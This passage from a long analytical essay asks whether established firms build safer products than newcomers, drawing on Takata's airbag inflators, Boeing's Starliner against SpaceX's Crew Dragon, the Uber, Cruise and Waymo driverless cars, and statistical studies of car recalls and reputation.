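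The story comes from Kobayashi's 2012 memoirs, so the wording may not be exact. If it is roughly right, Takada felt the fear that is supposed to make a firm with a good reputation careful. That fear kept Takata out of airbags only briefly. By 1987 the company was supplying them, and in 1991 it began making inflators in the United States.

An inflator is a steel canister of propellant that burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas within a fraction of a second. Skill with cloth does not help a firm make one. Takata worked with a rocket company to develop its inflators, but in 1997 explosions wrecked much of its American inflator plant, and it had to buy inflators from competitors and fly them to its customers. In *Takata's road to a deadly crisis*, Tabuchi cites a lawsuit in which Takata described its American business as struggling to survive. That business had little money to spare, although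 an old firm is supposed to be able to afford to wait until a product is ready.

### A propellant that changes with age

Takata switched to ammonium nitrate, which let it make smaller and cheaper inflators with less toxic fumes. *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, dates the change to 2001 from press reports, though some of the inflators that later burst were made in late 2000.

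Ammonium nitrate is sensitive to moisture and temperature changes. Takata pressed it into tablets, which had to stay dense to burn at the right speed. Moisture could get in at the factory or, over the years, through a seal in the canister. As the car heated and cooled, the tablets slowly became more porous. Porous propellant burns too fast, so the pressure in a crash could rise until the canister burst and threw pieces of steel at the driver. The risk was greatest in hot, humid places such as Florida and Puerto Rico.

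At least one competitor recognised the danger early. In the late 1990s General Motors asked its supplier Autoliv to match the price of Takata's new airbag. Autoliv's head chemist told Tabuchi that his team took the Takata design apart and saw the risk immediately. A colleague recalled that when they set off an inflator, it destroyed the test fixture. Autoliv reportedly told General Motors it would not copy the design. These are a rival's recollections nearly two decades later, and General Motors declined to comment on them. But a Takata engineer, Mark Lillie, also said he had warned his company in the late 1990s.

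Autoliv had chemists who tested the propellant and managers who were apparently willing to lose an order over the result. It was also an established supplier, so the firm's age does not explain why it saw the problem. General Motors was interested in Takata because of its price, not because it had a famous name. Tabuchi describes Takata as little known at the time.

### Honda's trust in its supplier

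Honda had worked hard to make its first airbags dependable. According to Honda's *The Airbag System*, its engineers went to the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas in 1983 to learn how to trace every way a system could fail. They first aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000 uses, but an executive made them tighten the target to one in a million. They replaced a sliding electrical contact because there was a remote chance it would lose connection at the instant of a crash.

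Nobody could confirm the target by testing, as Kobayashi himself wrote. By the rule of three, that would have taken about 3 million firings without a failure, and each firing destroys an inflator. Honda also tried the system in a fleet of 100 cars for over a year before putting it on sale in 1987. A trial that short would have been little use for detecting a propellant that might take six years or more to become dangerous.

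Honda relied heavily on what Takata told it about the inflators. When one burst in Alabama in 2004, Honda said Takata had assured it that this was an anomaly. After three more burst in 2007, Takata blamed moisture in a few weeks' production, and in November 2008 Honda recalled about 4,000 cars. The recall did not include the car of Ashley Parham, an 18-year-old who bumped another car in a school car park in Oklahoma in May 2009 and bled to death from a shrapnel wound. Honda then recalled more than 400,000 vehicles in the United States, and expanded the recall several times as Takata found more suspect batches.

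Takata's poor records made each recall harder to limit. In 1990 Honda had used bar codes to trace a bad batch of inflators to twelve cars in Japan and fixed the cars within days. Takata could not be certain which batches of propellant had gone into which of its later inflators, so carmakers had to recall hundreds of thousands of vehicles at a time. Claims Journal's *U.S. Agency Reports 28th Takata Air Bag Inflator Death Since 2009* (2024) reports that Honda has counted 20 deaths in Honda and Acura vehicles in the United States.

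Safety Research & Strategies' *Who Are the Victims of Takata's Fraud?* argues that Honda should have known. Honda was famous for sending engineers into suppliers' factories, and in 2000 it insisted on a different shape of propellant tablet only four months before production was due to start. Safety Research & Strategies has an interest in blaming Honda, because its president has advised lawyers who sue carmakers. But Honda knew of 11 ruptures by the end of 2009 and kept buying from Takata, which makes it hard to see Honda as merely deceived.

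Takata's inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured 400, according to the official count. Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* reports that 4.8 million vehicles there still have them. The worldwide death toll had passed 30 by late 2022, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles in November 2026. Airbags of all makes had saved almost 35,000 lives in the United States by 2014, so airbags are still worth having, but other manufacturers' airbags were saving lives without Takata's propellant.

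### Overconfidence and deception

In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion, and prosecutors charged three of its executives, as CollisionWeek reported. The plea agreement describes 15 years of falsified test results. Employees used the code "XX" for changing data, which they did mostly to remove extreme results and make the inflators look more consistent than they were. Of the $1 billion, $850 million was for the carmakers and $125 million for injured people.

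There were also signs of dishonesty on the factory floor. A former engineer at Takata's Georgia plant said workers cheated on a helium leak test by retesting leaking inflators until no helium was left to escape, then giving them new bar codes and shipping them. When he questioned this in 2001, his bosses told him not to come back to meetings. The New York Times also reported that Takata had secretly tested 50 old inflators in 2004, found that two cracked, and destroyed the data. Takata denied the tests took place.

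Even accurate tests of new inflators might have missed the main danger, which built up over years in a hot car. In 2015 independent auditors working for Honda examined test reports on four inflator designs. They found many manipulated results, but for three of the designs they found no potential safety risk from the reports. Accurate results would still have shown carmakers how much the inflators varied, which was a reason to ask more questions.

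AECL's conduct looks more like overconfidence, though not all of it was innocent. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the company had a system for following up accident reports, so some employees who denied earlier overdoses may not have known of any. According to the Texas physicist, the quality assurance manager was among those who denied them. Ignorance is a weak excuse for the manager, because AECL had carried out a recall over the Hamilton accident only seven months before.

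The difference matters to anyone checking a firm's work. After the second Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. Within two days of the accident, AECL had itself measured the overdose, and it stopped calling such an overdose impossible. Takata's managers already had results they chose to hide, so showing them the problem would have achieved less, and carmakers needed evidence that had not passed through Takata.

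### What an outsider could have checked

An inspector could have found the Therac-25's main weakness without reading its code, by comparing the machine with the Therac-20, listing the missing interlocks, and asking what had replaced each one. The answer was usually the software, which the safety analysis had left out. The inspector could have found another gap by asking to see the written test plan and asking who besides the programmer had checked the code.

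Few hospitals had time to check the safety of new machines themselves. J. A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, suggested that an independent panel should analyse the safety of each new type of machine before anyone used it. Some users did their own checking. The Vancouver clinic had added an extra interlock to its Therac-25, and AECL called the interlock redundant.

The most useful check on Takata was to take an inflator apart, as Autoliv did. Carmakers could also have aged inflators in heat and damp before firing them. Their industry group began requiring extra stability tests on ammonium nitrate inflators in 2004, but Tabuchi found that nobody seems to have enforced this. Testing old inflators from scrapyards would have required a large sample, because if 1 in 1,000 were ready to burst, firing 50 would reveal the problem only about 5% of the time. Random retests of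 finished inflators by someone from outside the plant could have caught the helium trick much more cheaply.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was badly placed to do any of this. In November 2009 it opened an inquiry that examined only whether the recalls had been prompt and wide enough, and it closed the inquiry six months later. It did not investigate the inflators themselves until June 2014. Senate staff found that NHTSA lacked the means to run its own tests and had 51 people to look for defects in all the country's vehicles.

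### Would a newcomer have done better?

A newcomer to radiation therapy would have had no old code to reuse or clean record to trust, so it might have kept the standard interlocks. But it might also have known less about why they were there. Frank Houston of the FDA observed at the time that much life-critical software came from small firms, especially medical device makers, and that these firms tended to resist the principles of safety engineering or not know them. This was his impression rather than a count of accidents, but it is a reason to doubt that a smaller, younger company would have tested the Therac-25's software more thoroughly.

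For comparison, Shepardson (2026), in *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese air bag component*, reports that NHTSA has linked 11 deaths to replacement airbag inflators from DTN, a Chinese manufacturer whose standing among carmakers was far below Takata's. DTN disputes the evidence. NHTSA believes the inflators probably entered the US illegally and cannot estimate how many there are.

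Even without that number, DTN's inflators look far more dangerous than Takata's. Takata's have caused roughly one death for every 2.4 million of the approximately 67 million inflators that carmakers have recalled in the United States. DTN's rate would be that low only if American cars contained about 26 million of its inflators, which is hardly plausible for smuggled spare parts. The comparison is rough, because recalls removed many Takata inflators before they could burst, while the deaths linked to DTN have all come since 2023. It is also unfair to newcomers in general, because most would sell openly to carmakers and have to pass their tests.

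## Incumbents and newcomers in the same field: crew capsules and driverless cars

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing was nearly a century old and had worked on the space shuttle and the station itself. SpaceX, founded in 2002, had never flown a person. Both had fixed-price contracts for the same job and the same target date of 2017, so they allow a fairer comparison than DuPont, Babcock & Wilcox, AECL or Takata did. Driverless cars offer a second comparison, between Waymo, Uber and Cruise, a start-up that General Motors (GM) bought.

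Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion, according to the NASA inspector general's summary of a June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. By late September 2026 it was about to launch its 14th crew for NASA, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). Boeing has carried one crew of two, who came home in a SpaceX capsule.

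### The clock error

Boeing launched its capsule, Starliner, without a crew on 20 December 2019. The capsule was supposed to set its clock from the rocket's, but NASA explained that the software read the rocket's clock too early, before the rocket set the correct time in the last part of the countdown. After separating, Starliner therefore behaved as if it were at a different point in the flight, and it used too much propellant to reach the space station. Controllers struggled to intervene because the capsule's radio was picking up interference.

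The clock error prompted Boeing's engineers to check the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit. They found a second error, which would have fired the wrong thrusters as the capsule separated from its service module, the section it discards before re-entry. The New York Times' *Scrutinizing SpaceX, NASA Overlooked Some Boeing Software Problems* (2020) reports that the two parts might have collided and the capsule might have burned up. The engineers corrected the error in time, but they might not have looked for it if the clock had worked.

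Quartz reported that Boeing had tested some of the code on mock-ups that differed from the final hardware. Boeing had also never run a full test from launch to docking, which might have caught the clock error. Henderson and Clark's work on architectural knowledge suggests looking for trouble in this kind of link, where one working part takes information from another. But the link was hardly new, since capsules had been riding on rockets since the 1960s.

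### Five thrusters and seven leaks

Starliner's thrusters had problems on every flight. NASASpaceflight (2026) counts them for the early attempts, and SpaceQ (2026) lists the faults that investigators found on the crewed flight.

| Attempt | Propulsion faults |
|---|---|
| December 2019, no crew | Ten thrusters failed. |
| August 2021, launch called off | 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during a countdown test. |
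| May 2022, no crew | Three thrusters failed, but the capsule docked. |
| June 2024, two astronauts | Five thrusters failed on the approach to the station, and seven of eight helium manifolds leaked. Another thruster failed on the way back. |

The thrusters burn fuel with an oxidiser that flows in through valves. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) describes what went wrong in 2024. The thrusters got so hot that some of the oxidiser turned to vapour on its way in. The heat also made seals in the valves swell and bulge, which restricted the flow. The capsule's computer detected abnormal pressure in five thrusters and stopped using them.

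Starliner could then no longer move forward towards the station. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, worked with controllers on the ground to recover four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. After three months of tests and arguments, NASA brought it back empty. During the descent a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one to control the capsule's rotation about one axis. Investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed any crew aboard. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for about ten days, spent 286 days in space.

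Boeing and NASA had known about the heat problem for years. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that tests before the 2019 flight had shown the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that inquiries into the earlier flights had often addressed an immediate cause or dismissed the fault as unexplained. Aerospace America quotes him as saying that even the immediate cause they identified was sometimes wrong.

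AECL made a similar mistake when it blamed a faulty switch for a Therac-25 overdose. But AECL's engineers told hospitals that overdoses were impossible, whereas NASA and Boeing flew astronauts even though they knew that thrusters had failed.

### What the 2026 report found

On 19 February 2026 NASA released an investigation team's report on the crewed flight and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category is broad. It includes the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which killed 14 astronauts, but also the landing of a research aircraft that had recently come down in Houston with its wheels up, injuring nobody. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the category covers any accident costing $2 million or more, as well as some losses of control, and that Isaacman put the cost of the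 Starliner mishap at about $200 million. The thruster failures are better evidence of the danger to the crew than the classification is.

The investigators identified three root causes. NASA was not closely involved early in the programme, so it learned too little about the capsule. Boeing had not done enough systems engineering, which means making sure all the parts work together, and the capsule's thrusters operated outside their tested limits. And NASA's managers wanted two successful suppliers so much that they accepted more risk.

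The team also interviewed people about how NASA and Boeing had decided whether Starliner was safe enough to bring the astronauts home. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One said that opposing the majority was like "pushing a rock uphill". This reversal helps a firm with a strong reputation, because doubters have to find proof that may not exist yet in a new field.

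Boeing could afford to absorb more than $2 billion in extra costs and keep the programme going, but its wealth did not give the engineers an unhurried schedule. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch, so staff were under constant pressure to finish even though the capsule flew years late.

Isaacman is not a neutral witness, because he was criticising his predecessors' decisions and had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule as a private astronaut. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and the inspector general also faulted NASA's oversight in an audit.

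NASA plans to fly Starliner again in January 2027, with cargo and no crew. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that if the flight goes well, astronauts could follow in mid-2028 on a Starliner with redesigned thruster valves. The upgrades and the certification of a new rocket will cost NASA another $359 million.

### Whom NASA watched

In July 2020 Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs a website about the agency, asked why NASA's checks had worked so well for SpaceX and so badly for Boeing, whose software errors the agency had missed. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, replied that people naturally pay more attention to a newer approach (Cowing 2020, *Update On Starliner's Flawed Debut (Update)*). SpaceX's way of developing software was less traditional, he said, "and so we may have had a few more people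 looking at that." NASA was more used to Boeing's process because it had worked with Boeing on the shuttle and the station.

The inspector general reached a similar conclusion six years later, finding that NASA had at first been overconfident in Boeing because the company had so much experience in space and was using components that had flown before. The agency accepted unrealistic schedules and did not use its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training. Howell (2026), in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*, reports that the auditors thought the data would probably have helped make the crew safer.

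This is more direct evidence than anything from Three Mile Island that a firm's reputation can mislead, because the customer admitted that familiarity had affected how closely it scrutinized a firm.

Stich's explanation also suits both organisations, because misdirecting oversight is less embarrassing for NASA than choosing a poor design, and having too few inspectors is less embarrassing for Boeing than running too few tests. Stich said only that NASA "may have" had more people on SpaceX, and the press accounts of the briefing give no staff numbers.

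Two facts suggest that uneven scrutiny was only part of the problem. First, Kathy Lueders, then NASA's head of human spaceflight, said the agency had not asked either company for a high-level plan for combining and testing complex parts, because it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. SpaceX's first test flight to the station succeeded without NASA seeing such a plan. Second, NASA watched Boeing more closely after 2019. It put its own people alongside Boeing's software team, planned more audits, and joined an investigation that produced 80 recommendations. Much of this extra attention went to software, where the last failure had been, but the crewed flight still went wrong in the propulsion system.

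When a reporter asked in 2026 about oversight of SpaceX, Isaacman said that NASA's approach should not depend on who the contractor was or how well it had done before. SpaceX, once the newcomer, now has a long run of successes, so NASA could easily make the same mistake with it.

### The capsule SpaceX blew up

SpaceX had serious failures of its own. It lost a rocket carrying cargo to the International Space Station in 2015, and another exploded on its launch pad in 2016. On 20 April 2019, one of its Crew Dragon capsules exploded during a ground test of the engines meant to carry astronauts away from a failing rocket. Nobody was hurt. The capsule had returned from an uncrewed trip to the station six weeks earlier.

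SpaceX's investigators traced the explosion to a small leak.

1. Some liquid oxidiser leaked past a valve into a pipe meant for helium.
2. Just before the engines were due to fire, the system released high-pressure helium into the pipe.
3. The helium drove the liquid into a titanium valve at high speed.
4. The valve ignited, which the engineers had not expected titanium to do under those conditions.

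SpaceX replaced the valves with discs that keep the pipe sealed until the helium bursts them open.

By May 2019 SpaceX had lost two rockets and a capsule, while Boeing's Starliner had not yet flown. Ranking the companies by accidents would have put Boeing first, but SpaceX had flown far more often and so had more chances to fail. Engineering methods also affect the count. In 2019 NASA's safety panel described SpaceX as repeatedly building, testing and changing its designs, whereas Boeing did more of its analysis before it built anything. A company that works SpaceX's way will have more failures early on, when nobody is on board.

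That is a reason to be cautious about using early explosions as evidence, but it doesn't make them a good sign. The ground test revealed a fault that could have killed a crew, and SpaceX had already flown a capsule of that design to the station without finding it.

### Why SpaceX may have done better

Closer scrutiny is one possible reason, and SpaceX's more recent practice is another. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* notes that SpaceX's cargo capsule has been in service since 2012. SpaceX had flown about 20 cargo missions to the station before it carried astronauts. It gained experience from them in docking, re-entry and keeping a capsule working in orbit, but not in keeping people alive.

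Boeing's experience was longer but less recent. The companies that built America's Mercury, Gemini and Apollo capsules became part of Boeing only in the 1990s, through its purchase of Rockwell's space business and its merger with McDonnell Douglas. Their engineers had designed those capsules in the 1950s and 1960s, so after 50 years Boeing had few people left who had designed a crew capsule.

On this reading, the two companies are a poor test of whether old records carry over, because SpaceX, the newcomer, had the more relevant record. At least by 2019, a regulator would have had good reasons to trust SpaceX based on the companies' recent work on similar products, but not based on their age or fame.

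The contracts may also have mattered, though it is unclear how. Boeing had $1.6 billion more than SpaceX, so a shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. A fixed price gives a company a reason to save on tests, but SpaceX had the same incentive and a smaller budget. The terms might have hurt Boeing more because it was more used than SpaceX to a different arrangement. For the Space Launch System, a large rocket that Boeing helps to build, NASA owns much of the design and oversees the suppliers more directly. If some of Boeing's earlier reliability came from NASA checking its work, Boeing would have lost that advantage when NASA stepped back. This explanation is plausible but untested.

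The two companies' methods also affected how much NASA could see. SpaceX tracked its hardware designs with its own software and gave NASA almost complete access. NASA's safety panel said in 2018 that the agency's engineers could look up the current state of the design almost immediately. Investigators found that Boeing did not adequately oversee the subcontractors it relied on. SpaceX's openness may therefore explain some of the closer scrutiny it received, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the inspectors from the effect of the firm. NASA seems to have thought SpaceX's method had merit, since BNN Bloomberg reported in 2020 that the agency planned to apply lessons from the company's approach to software.

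There are at least four explanations here and only two companies, so the outcome can't show which one is right.

### How safe is Crew Dragon?

Neither capsule has killed anyone, so deaths don't show which is safer. SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions by June 2026, according to the inspector general. With no crew lost, the 95% upper limit on the chance of losing a crew is about 22% per flight. NASA required a chance of no more than 1 in 270, and showing that from flights alone, at the same confidence level, would take about 800 without a loss. NASA's confidence in Crew Dragon therefore has to rest mostly on tests, analysis and the cargo record.

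The near misses are more informative. If the two capsules were equally likely to have a mishap as serious as Starliner's, the one such mishap in 13 crewed flights would have had a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, of happening on Starliner's only crewed flight. Thruster failures on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights make bad luck an even less likely explanation. It is therefore reasonable to think that Starliner, as it flew in 2024, was the more dangerous capsule. Isaacman called it less reliable for crew survival than other crewed vehicles.

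### Uber's test car

The three driverless-car companies are harder to sort into incumbents and newcomers.

| Company | Origin | Owner's record with cars | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Began in 2009 as a project at Google | None | Runs the largest American robotaxi service |
| Cruise | Start-up founded in 2013, which GM bought in 2016 | More than a century of making them | GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
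| Uber's driverless unit | Set up in 2015 by a ride-hailing company founded in 2009 | None in making them | Uber sold it in December 2020 |

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. When the software detected an emergency, it waited a second before responding, because Uber had added a delay to prevent braking at false alarms.

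The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its computer was driving. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. As with the Therac-25, a newer system had replaced an older protection that would probably have worked, but this time a newcomer had removed a protection that an incumbent had built.

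Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was watching a video on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for its poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight. Uber had moved its test cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit.

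The case against Uber rests on what investigators learned about the software, the braking and the operator, because the death rate alone would not have shown that its cars were dangerous. The cars had driven roughly 3 million test miles by the time of the fatal crash, so one death is a rate of about 33 per 100 million miles, compared with a little over 1 for American drivers. But with a single death, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 186, which includes the human rate.

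### Did GM's habits reach Cruise?

Cruise began as a start-up, so it is a better test of whether a parent company's habits carry over to a unit it buys than of whether an old carmaker can build a safe driverless car.

In 2014 GM admitted that some of its staff had known for about a decade about a faulty ignition switch that could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. GM's own compensation fund attributed at least 124 deaths to the fault. GM hired an outside lawyer to find out why nobody had acted, dismissed 15 employees, and set up a programme for staff to report safety concerns. It bought Cruise in 2016. If subsidiaries easily learn from their parent companies' mistakes, Cruise should have been unusually quick to give regulators bad news.

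On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic, so it moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it badly injured the trapped pedestrian.

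When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, according to an outside review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff at the meetings planned to rely on a full video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video at some meetings, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits.

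Quinn Emanuel did not find evidence that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise paid for the review, so the milder conclusions deserve some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

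The simplest reading is that Cruise did not learn GM's hard-won lesson in seven years under its ownership. That fits Silbey's argument that managers can't install a safety culture. GM had even tried one of the more promising ways to pass on a lesson, which is to send senior people. Its former president, Dan Ammann, ran Cruise from 2019 until GM dismissed him in December 2021 and Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, took over.

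But GM may not have tried very hard to pass its habits on. It let Cruise operate largely as a separate company, partly so that Cruise could keep moving as fast as a start-up. GM also told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, which put pressure on Cruise to expand. After the crash, GM intervened much more. Vogt resigned, GM's top lawyer helped to run the company, and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders. So the case is stronger evidence that a parent company's habits don't spread by themselves than that they can't spread.

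The case also gives little support to the idea that an established firm takes more care because it has a reputation to lose. The cars were Chevrolets, but the service used Cruise's name, so GM's reputation was less exposed. GM's losses were mostly financial. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it withdrew in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM could survive a loss like that, but by then most of the money was gone whether or not Cruise behaved well, so the loss gave GM little reason to take more care.

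### Waymo's figures and its freeway problem

Waymo has by far the best evidence of safety. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's latest analysis, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo counts crashes that involve its cars, whoever was at fault, and divides them by the distance driven. It estimates a human rate from police records in the same cities, then adjusts it for the streets its cars use most and for crashes that people never report to the police. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the human rate, and critics can reasonably question its size, but modest errors in it can't explain a gap of 82%. If the true human rate were 30% lower than Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have about 74%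 fewer injury crashes.

Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers would cause only about three over 270 million miles at the national rate, too few to show a difference reliably. Waymo's analysis also compares its cars with human drivers, so it can't show that Waymo was safer than Cruise or Uber. Neither company drove enough miles without a human at the wheel for a good comparison of serious injuries.

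In November 2026 Waymo had trouble on freeways, where it had less experience. It had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier, so most of its 270 million miles were on city streets. On 11 November California's DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the agency acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country.

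Waymo issued two recalls the following week. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

Waymo had already faced this problem earlier in the year. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall after cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Despite its excellent average safety record, Waymo fixed a specific fault incompletely, as Boeing had done with Starliner's thrusters.

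The freeway incidents also show that a company's record on one kind of road may not carry over to another. A regulator looking only at the 82% would have had no reason to act. California's DMV restricted the cars on freeways after reviewing four incidents in which nobody was hurt, but let them continue on city streets, where the evidence of their safety was much stronger.

### How much so few firms can settle

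The capsules provide one comparison between an incumbent and a newcomer, and the newcomer did better. If the two kinds of firm were equally safe on average, newcomers would still do better in half of all such comparisons. They would have to do better in five out of five before chance became an unlikely explanation, since that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. After a thousand flights of Crew Dragon and Starliner, NASA would know precisely how safe each capsule was, but it would still have compared only one incumbent with one newcomer.

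The result for cars depends on how the companies are classified, because there are only three and moving one to the other group is enough to reverse the conclusion. Waymo and Uber were both newcomers to making cars, but Waymo has the best safety record in the field and Uber caused the field's best-known death. Cruise could count as a newcomer because of its founders or as an incumbent because of its owner. Waymo could even count as a success for incumbents if Google is considered an old software company with a reputation for reliability.

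Starliner shows that long experience and ample money are not enough to make a firm safer than a newcomer. Uber's case shows that having no old habits to unlearn doesn't necessarily make a newcomer safer either. The 2020 statements by NASA's managers also show that a customer can look less closely at a firm's work because it trusts the firm's name, although one admission can't show how often this happens.

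NASA hired both companies, so it did not have to know in advance which was safer. When Starliner failed, another capsule was available to bring the astronauts home. But NASA flew people on Starliner before it was ready partly because it wanted to keep two suppliers.

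## What large samples of firms show

With only one pair of capsule makers, luck could explain which one did better. Luck is a less likely explanation in a sample of dozens of firms, and several researchers have used the American car market. Federal law has required carmakers there to meet safety standards since 1966, and the government keeps a record of every recall.

### Car makes and their recalls

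Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, studied 46 makes of car sold in the United States from 1975 to 1999. These makes had 1,853 recalls, of which 1,000 were severe, meaning the defect was a significant hazard.

Rhee measured each make's reputation by averaging its previous five years of reliability ratings from *Consumer Reports*, which asks owners what has gone wrong with their cars. Rhee then rescaled the averages so that the best make each year scored 1 and the worst scored 0. This score is closer to a published track record than to public opinion, so using it is a fairly direct way to test whether reliable cars are also safe.

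Makes with better scores had somewhat fewer recalls. The correlation was −0.28 for all recalls and −0.22 for severe ones, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Market share predicted severe recalls better, with a correlation of 0.45, because makes that sold more cars had more recalls.

Rhee then controlled for market share, range of models, the make's age, whether it was American, and its recalls the year before. Including the previous year's recalls means that the analysis mostly tests whether a make was improving. With these controls, a higher score no longer predicted fewer recalls in a straight line. A curve fitted better. For a make with score R, the model multiplies the expected number of severe recalls by

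exp(2.093R − 2.205R²)

| Score | Make near that score in 1999 | Severe recalls, relative to a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hyundai | 1.00 |
| 0.22 (one standard deviation below the mean) | Chevrolet | 1.42 |
| 0.49 (the mean) | Saab | 1.64 |
| 0.76 (one standard deviation above the mean) | Toyota | 1.37 |
| 1 | Lexus | 0.89 |

Middling makes did worst. Lexus and Hyundai, at opposite ends of the ratings in 1999, had the same number of recalls.

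Rhee suggests that car makes with poor reputations look hard for defects because they can see they are behind their rivals, while those with good reputations do so because a defect would fall short of their own past standards. Rhee also suggests that a middling make feels neither pressure strongly, but admits the explanation is speculative because the study had no data on each firm's target standards. A make's age had no detectable effect on severe recalls once the model included the other factors.

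### Choosing between two firms

A correlation of −0.22 means that reputation accounts for about 5% of the variation in severe recalls. If a buyer picked two makes at random and chose the one with the better score, they would get the make with fewer severe recalls about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The 57% is approximate because it assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, and recall counts are more uneven than that.

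The better-rated make is more likely to have the better safety record if the two reputations are far apart. A make with a reputation one standard deviation above the mean would average about 1.0 severe recalls a year, and a make one standard deviation below it about 1.6. But each make's recall count varies so much around its average that the better-rated make would still have the better record only about 62% of the time.

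An insurer covering hundreds of firms could profit from odds like these, but a regulator deciding whether one drug pump may go on sale would learn very little from them. Even 57% may be too high, since American makes tended to have lower scores and more recalls, partly because they were bigger and sold a wider range of models. Once Rhee adjusted for such differences, the linear relationship between a better reputation and fewer recalls disappeared.

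### Why recalls are a poor measure of safety

A carmaker can recall a car because the car is dangerous or because the company is careful, and a recall count doesn't show which. GM's faulty ignition switch added nothing to the company's recall count while staff kept quiet about the defect.

*Attribute-based product reputation as a market signal* (Cavazos, Rutherford and Shahzad, 2023) examined 17,879 recalls by 15 manufacturers from 1967 to 2016. Products with good reputations were more likely to be recalled, both voluntarily by manufacturers and by order of regulators. If reputable makers recall cars that others would leave on the road, Rhee's figures understate how much safer their cars are. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) found that news coverage affected how many severe defects managers chose to recall, but had no effect on recalls that the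 government ordered.

Rhee's makes are also not all separate firms. Buick, Cadillac, Chevrolet, Oldsmobile and Pontiac all belonged to GM, and Lexus belongs to Toyota. The data can't show whether a parent company's habits carried over to each of its brands, which was the question about GM and Cruise.

### The price of a recall

A famous firm should take more care if it has more to lose, and some evidence suggests that it does. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, found that highly reputed carmakers suffered a larger market penalty after a recall than other carmakers did. The penalty was smaller if buyers had few equally reputable alternatives, or if the carmaker was known as a specialist. A famous pump maker with no comparable rival would therefore have less to lose from a recall than one would expect from its fame alone.

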